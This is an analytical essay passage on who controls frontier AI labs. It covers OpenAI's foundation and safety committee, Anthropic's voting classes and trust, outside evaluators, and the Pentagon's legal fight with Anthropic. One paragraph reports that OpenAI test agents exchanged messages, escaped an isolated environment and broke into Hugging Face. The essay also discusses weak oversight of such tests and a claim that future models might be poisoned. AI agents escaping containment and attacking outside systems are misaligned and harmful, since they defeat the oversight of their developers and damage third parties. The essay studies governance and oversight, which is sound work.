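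The details of the approval right are in a board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the foundation and the company. OpenAI has published neither, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee has to approve, for example, how the company tests a model before release.

### What the shareholders can do

After the restructuring, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026). The foundation's stake was then valued at about $130 billion and Microsoft's at about $135 billion.

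Shareholders can't appoint directors, but with two-thirds of the votes they can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the change, points out this clause in the company's charter. Some accounts miss it, including Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, which says only the foundation can appoint or remove directors.

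If each ordinary share carries one vote, the clause is hard to use. Employees and other investors hold 47%, so they could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft. Even with Microsoft, they would need the votes of about 90% of all shares outside the foundation (66.7 ÷ 74), and the foundation would then choose the replacements.

New investment makes it slightly easier for shareholders other than the foundation to remove a director. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the foundation's stake fell to 22.3% if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money. Microsoft's stake would have fallen to about 23% if it bought none of the new shares. Removing a director would then take the votes of about 86% of the shares outside the foundation, and Microsoft could still block it.

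Microsoft gets more of its influence from contracts than from votes. Their October 2025 deal gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's earlier rights excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI if it thought that was best for humanity. Not For Private Gain criticizes the new terms for dropping this exclusion. The nonprofit can still stop an unsafe model, but it no longer has a separate right to govern AGI.

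### The safety committee's record

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted.

This is better evidence than most safety bodies can offer, because the committee has used its power and the company has complied. But Kolter didn't explain in his testimony why the committee wanted the delays, and it is hard to know how much they hurt OpenAI. The company might respond differently if the committee held back a major model for months while a rival released one.

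Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages in May. In late June, staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping was unnecessary. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were behind the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

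Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. By September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent safety incidents, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

The power to halt a release would not have prevented this break-in, because the models had not been released. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", so it could perhaps have stopped the tests. But it could have done so only if someone had told it about them, and part-time directors depend heavily on what the company's managers choose to report.

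A staff of their own would help, but there is no public sign that they have one. The foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes their jobs, which include running grant programmes, finance and operations. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

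The foundation's directors could give the committee a substantial staff, and neither money nor legal authority seems to prevent it. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and research access that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee doesn't have a substantial staff, that is largely the directors' own decision.

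Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so to replace the company's leadership they would have to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if they put the company first, the foundation's right to appoint directors would mainly protect them from large shareholders. A charity's shares would then keep them in place, and they would resemble the self-perpetuating managers Berle and Means described.

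The critics also count six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in OpenAI's suppliers and partners. Taylor and Adam D'Angelo run companies that build products on its models, and David Vélez and Robin Vince run banks that are customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in an AI data-centre fund. Some of these ties are more worrying than others, because a company whose own product depends on the newest model may have much more to gain from a rushed release than a bank that buys an AI service.

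The foundation's directors choose their own successors. Five outside groups can remove ICANN's board, but OpenAI's foundation has no equivalent. Anyone who thinks its directors are neglecting the mission therefore has to persuade them or persuade a public official to take them to court.

### Who can enforce the agreement

Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a Delaware charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are all of humanity, but only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the attorney general.

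California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a signed agreement with OpenAI that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. He has no veto, so to block one of these changes he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he presented the concessions as a way to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and made safety a priority.

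A year later, he sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the charitable foundation that is supposed to supervise it. The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies that no charity controls.

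Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

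The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The 2025 agreement entitled Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior company staff and timely information about OpenAI's operations, so if the accusation is true, the agreement has worked poorly as a source of information.

Musk's 2024 lawsuit went further and challenged the for-profit structure itself. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left its board, alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a commitment to keep it a charity. He wanted the structure undone and $150 billion paid to a charitable trust.

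On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the court never decided whether the founders' early promises had created a charitable trust, or whether the restructuring had breached it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that this would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact.

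The trial still produced evidence that others could use, including Kolter's and Taylor's testimony. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta to revisit his agreement, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

Delaware law also lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance its public purpose against profit. Apart from the foundation, the OpenAI shareholders who qualify are mostly large investors, who have little reason to object that the company favors profit too much. If OpenAI listed its shares, a holding worth $2 million would be enough, so many more shareholders could sue.

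### The first year's deadlines

The OpenAI Foundation needed to have a second director from outside the company's board by late October 2026. On 9 September, it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government body that evaluates frontier models, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

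The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, since only two of the 11 directors are now independent of the company's board. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) suggests he will not be a docile board member. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he says outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results that they can verify.

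The company also promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. By early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring, it does not appear to have published one. Not For Private Gain had asked it to use the report to explain what the committee did before the July incident and how directors who sit on both boards handle their conflicting duties.

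Some outside scrutiny may also come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI's work from inside the company under agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation has an agreed scope and can publish its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. The assessors can't halt a test or a release, but the safety committee can, and they could be very useful to it if they told its members about problems that managers had missed or played down.

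### A public listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and hoped for a valuation above $1 trillion, according to the research firm Sacra. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety.

A listing alone would not end the foundation's control, because the foundation would still choose the directors through its Class N shares. But the California agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up those shares. Investors who wanted an ordinary company could press the board to do so, and most of its members are also directors of the company. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers, and the contract behind the committee's approval right, will remain in force after the listing.

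### Profits, safety and the case for the new structure

Altman defends the restructuring partly by arguing that the old profit caps suited a world with one dominant AGI project, whereas many companies are now building AGI. OpenAI also told California that many potential investors had stayed away because of its nonprofit governance. In return for giving up the caps, the foundation received a stake that made it one of the richest charities in the world, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

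Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. It never disclosed the full details of the caps, so suppose they would have taken effect once the company had paid out $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit had a 2% share of the profits below that point, its reported stake in 2023. If the company paid out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old rules, compared with $130 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old rules and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout were about $1.3 trillion.

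So the foundation is better off in more ordinary futures and worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely rich, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. Obsolete asks why investors would fight to remove the caps unless they thought OpenAI might reach them. The foundation will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This would recover some of the loss, but it also gives the foundation, which can halt a release, a financial reason to prefer faster releases.

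On safety, OpenAI points to its own restraint. In an essay described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They want shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. The pause is the best evidence so far that the foundation can make the company give up something valuable, but only if the safety committee ordered it. If the managers decided on it themselves, it is evidence of their caution, and the foundation's control remains largely untested.

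## Anthropic's share classes and its trust

OpenAI's foundation chooses all of the company's directors. At Anthropic, the seven founders and an outside trust divide that job. They kept this arrangement when the company went public, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with regulators before the sale, describes five classes of common stock.

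| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
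| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes cover matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A shares and generally convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer. A pension fund that bought Google's Class N stake could therefore vote it, although Google can't.

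### What the public bought

The main offering was 980 million Class A shares at $83 each. Anthropic sold 956.4 million of them and the founders sold the rest, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. They put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others could receive later. At $83 a share, that is about 18 billion shares, so the main offering was about 5.4% of the company.

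The buyers' share of the votes depends on how many Class A shares exist. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding after the sale at around 239 million shares, or 3.2% of the class, which implies a total of about 7.5 billion. The buyers' 980 million shares were therefore about 13% of Class A and carried about 6.5% of general votes (0.13 × 49.9%). Buyers got a slightly larger share of the votes than of the company, because many of the other shares are Class N or don't exist yet.

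The banks that managed the sale also used their option to buy another 147 million shares. This brought the final offering to 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or roughly 6% of the company and 7% of general votes.

The founders together hold about 1.67 billion shares, or about 9% of the company, including options and stock they have yet to receive. These shares carry about 11% of general votes, and the Class F share brings the founders' total to about 61%.

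Anthropic also sold 313 million Class N shares privately, for about $26 billion, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. These companies got no general votes, but several of them could still influence Anthropic because they supply the chips or data centres it needs. Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI either when it helped to bring Sam Altman back.

### How four founders can outvote everyone else

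The founders' single Class F share always carries 0.501 / 0.499, or about 1.004, times the combined votes of Class A. With 7.5 billion Class A shares, it carries about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would automatically gain about a billion votes.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore can't direct it alone. But any four founders can, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and they would win even if the other three founders and every other shareholder voted against them.

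If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder left and the other six split three to three. If 60% of Class A votes were in favour of a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would also count in favour, and the proposal would pass. Outside shareholders could therefore decide the result when the founders are deadlocked.

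The founders' economic stake could also become very small. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the offering before losing a vote on the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still have 50.1% of general votes. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80%, which would leave them with a little under 2% of the company.

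A founder can lose a place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. The special votes start to expire once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then has to wait another 450 days before taking the share back without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. So the arrangement would last about 18 months after the group fell below three founders, and longer if a successor filled the empty place, which the filing seems to allow.

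Even then, shareholders couldn't quickly replace the board. Directors would start serving three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, according to a Reuters article on the filing published by KSL. The trust would also keep its right to choose most of the directors.

### A public fund with half of the Class A shares

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would hold stock in AI companies. Such a fund is appealing because the public would share in the companies' profits and perhaps gain some control over them. The same month, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Democrats were paying attention to "growing populist discontent with AI".

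A fund that held half of Anthropic's Class A shares would own about 3.75 billion shares, worth $311 billion at the offering price, or about 21% of the company. It would have just under 25% of general votes. Four founders could outvote it on any ordinary question, and it would have no say over the directors chosen by the trust. Buying all the other Class A shares would raise its share of general votes to only 49.9%, and buying Class N shares would add none.

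With half of Class A, the fund could probably also block charter changes that would make that class's rights worse, because Delaware law gives the class a separate vote on them. It could sue the directors for neglecting Anthropic's public purpose, as could anyone with $2 million of shares (about 24,100 shares at the offering price). But courts usually defer to directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision.

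Anthropic could issue a public fund any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. The fund would therefore be a good way to share the company's profits, but it would work poorly for directing the company unless the law that created it also changed the voting rules.

### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, elects four of the seven directors. The Class F and Class A holders elect the other three. Two of those three were Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, when Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

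The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit. They would have to persuade their four appointees on the board to do it, or replace any who refused. If the other three directors supported the chief executive, one defection or vacancy among the trust's four would prevent a majority. The trustees would have to go through the same process to delay a model or change its specification. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

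After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, customers and investors asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled telling them it couldn't. But a trust that could never remove a chief executive would offer little protection against a bad one. Anthropic's trustees have a legal route to removing the company's chief executive, but nobody knows whether it would work under the pressure that OpenAI's directors faced.

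Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose new trustees in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The directors of OpenAI's foundation also choose their own successors.

By October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke formerly led the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had already left, though Anthropic had announced his appointment only that year.

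None of the four is known mainly for research on keeping AI under human control. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was known mainly for such research, and he has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston thinks the trust is now well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption but less well equipped to consider loss of control, although Bernanke has endorsed a book about that danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body.

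### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the filing. The employees' Class E shares give them votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

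Anthropic's employees would have a formal role in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when employees could only threaten to leave. Tying their votes to charitable pledges makes them less likely to vote to enrich themselves, though a donor may still want a higher share price to give more away. Employees also depend on the company's managers for their jobs.

This route gives the founders great influence over a body that is supposed to check them. By Grossman and Hart's definition, the founders and employees jointly hold part of Anthropic's residual control, because they can have the final word if the trust and the company disagree. But the founders can't overrule the trust alone. They would have to convince employees, who know the company well and may take its safety promises seriously.

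Class E expires when Class F does. The trust's share has no expiry date, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. So the trust should become more powerful over time, unless someone uses the special votes to weaken it first.

The filing also covers the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to weigh the public benefit purpose in the company's charter, whoever appointed them, but they would decide how much weight to give it.

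### How the trust has used its power

Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the arrival of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given directors appointed by the trust a majority on the board. Another director, Jay Kreps, left on 22 May. Kingston calculated that this left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders, so the first majority lasted 38 days.

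It was also unclear who belonged to that majority. Kingston first supposed that the trust had appointed Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. If so, the majority meant to supervise management included the company's president. The new structure is clearer because shareholders, rather than the trust, will elect her.

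The trustees' other known work is mostly advising Anthropic's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and manage its risks. The company usually decides in private what to do with the advice. The trust seems never to have removed a director.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, only through a restricted access programme. This would be an important example of the trust's power if the trustees had brought it about, but The Straits Times presents it as the company's own decision, and the trustees could not have ordered it. Even if the trustees recommended it, their power would not have been tested if managers already wanted a cautious release.

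A clearer test would be a dispute in which the trustees wanted a costly delay and the founders didn't. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board would presumably hear about such a dispute early. Its members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed to go public.

### The case for insulation

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that the company must be free to act against its shareholders' financial interests. Otherwise, a fund that bought a large stake could demand faster releases, and a hostile buyer could take over the company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a warning in the prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger more difficult, which is part of its appeal for a company that worries about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands.

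The filing cites Anthropic's choice not to build image and video generators as an example of restraint. Those products could have made money, but Anthropic chose to use its computing power for research and safety instead. The choice fits the argument, though it may also have been good business, because the same computing power could support the coding tools and other products that Anthropic sells.

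Investors readily accepted the terms. Demand for the shares was nearly seven times the number available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz. Founders' voting control hasn't generally hurt investors in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more control, so the control itself may not explain the difference.

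Votes are also only one source of commercial pressure. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and about half of that is due by 2030. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. During a long pause, Anthropic would still owe many of those payments while customers moved to other developers, which would put pressure on the founders even if no shareholder complained.

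The founders may also want to move quickly. According to thezvi, the filing includes a plan to have AI do more of the work of building better AI, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Freedom from shareholder control lets the founders speed up as well as slow down.

The main weakness of the company's case is that investors can't replace the founders, customers can only leave, and the public has no vote. According to UA.News, the prospectus warns that the founders' and trustees' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. Berle and Means's worry about managers with little of their own money at stake doesn't yet apply to Anthropic's founders, but the 98% rule would let them keep their power after giving up most of their shares.

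### Control by one person

The 2026 stock market listing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk, The Straits Times notes. Public shareholders have little hope of removing the people in charge at either SpaceX or Anthropic, though the two companies distribute power differently internally.

Dario Amodei needs three other founders to win a disputed shareholder vote, and he doesn't choose most of the directors. Musk, who has tried to change Grok's answers himself, doesn't need co-founders' agreement. Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, so they may think alike. But an embarrassing or alarming plan is less likely to go ahead if it needs four people's approval than if it needs only one person's.

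### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

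Anthropic compared the six to examiners who work inside a bank. But a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR's staff can't stop a training run or a release. However much they see, they have no control over Anthropic by the definition in *Who Can Say No?*

Outside reports could still help the trustees, who do have some power. Trustees with other jobs can't follow everything that happens in a company with about 5,300 employees, and managers have an interest in what the trustees hear. A report that managers can't veto gives the trustees a second source of information. If METR warned about a model and the directors ignored it, the trustees could replace the four directors they elect, but Anthropic might release the model before the new directors first met.

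## The Pentagon dispute and state power over models it does not own

The US government holds no votes at Anthropic, but in February 2026 it demanded the right to use the company's model for anything the law allows. The company refused, and the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from military work. By December, the two sides had been in court for nine months, and each had won a major ruling.

### Two limits on military use

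The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the relationship in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

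Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial model. Anthropic allowed its use for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. But the company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

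In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records for millions of phones and use a model to build a profile of each owner, a task too large for human staff.

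### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Officials were also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the executive's question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

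Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

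Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and told contractors not to use it in their work for the department. But on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both Trump's order to the agencies and the designation under the other law.

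On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the second designation. In their *Order* (2026), they left the merits undecided and weighed only the harm each side would suffer while the case continued. They compared a financial risk to one company with the risk of interfering in the military's choice of AI supplier during a war, and sided with the government. MeriTalk explained that the two decisions kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies.

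Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. The law before her, section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She found that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms doesn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

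Michael's email and the government's continuing work with Anthropic on its cybersecurity model, Mythos, helped persuade Lin that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The government's explanation had also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access or alter a model already running on military systems, the government argued that a future version might be poisoned.

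On 3 September, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. His statement was less defiant than it sounded, because Lin had struck down only the designation before her, and the one in Washington was still in force.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation 2–1 on 25 September. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its good intentions make no difference. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that this reading could also cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

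Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and thought the law required deception or subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts could disagree about the definition because they applied different laws. Their disagreement about the facts is harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted against Anthropic because of the company's public criticism, while Katsas found that it acted because the company refused to sign.

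Neither decision is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against any contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

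The courts have not decided whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. The Trump administration apparently dropped its threat to use the act before the designation, as Lawfare noted. The rulings also don't settle when AI surveillance of Americans would be lawful.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses military AI, but they have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. Katsas wrote that both sides had pointed to serious dangers, and that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance them. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no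 harm.

A soldier who relies on a model needs to know what it will do, but it isn't always clear where Anthropic's limits apply. For example, analysts tracking a foreign suspect may collect messages from Americans, and a missile defence system may have to fire before a person can approve it. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone for permission when it needed an exception, but that would work poorly in the middle of a battle.

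Anthropic replies that it knows where its product fails, like an engine maker, which can refuse to certify an engine for a use it considers unsafe even if the use is legal. The company also says it never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

"Any lawful use" also gives officials a lot of discretion, because government lawyers are usually the first to judge what is lawful, and a secret surveillance programme may run for years before a court examines it. But a company's contract is a weak substitute for a law, since the company can change its terms or sell to someone else. Congress would have to pass a law to set a lasting limit on AI surveillance.

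These positions conflict more over the punishment than over the contract. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Ending the agreement alone would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A penalty that large can influence companies that are not yet in a dispute with the government.

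### Control of a copy and control of the next version

The Pentagon had much more operational control over Claude than an ordinary customer has. Once a model was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read the requests sent to it, change it or shut it down. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

Anthropic's control came from training, through which it decided how each new version would behave. The majority in Washington thought this was enough to create a risk, because the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

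People disagree about how far training had limited Claude in practice. In 2025, the commercial model refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident supports the government's claim that a supplier's training can interfere with lawful work. But Lin pointed out that the CDC was not using Claude Gov, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model before approving it. Testing could catch a model that refused ordinary military tasks, but would be much less likely to find a carefully hidden fault.

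### What rival models changed

Rival models made it easier for Anthropic to refuse and for the Pentagon to accept the refusal. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had other customers too, and the publicity seems to have helped the company. Claude rose to second place in the app store, and Anthropic's reported valuation later passed $900 billion.

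The Pentagon still took time to change suppliers. It kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

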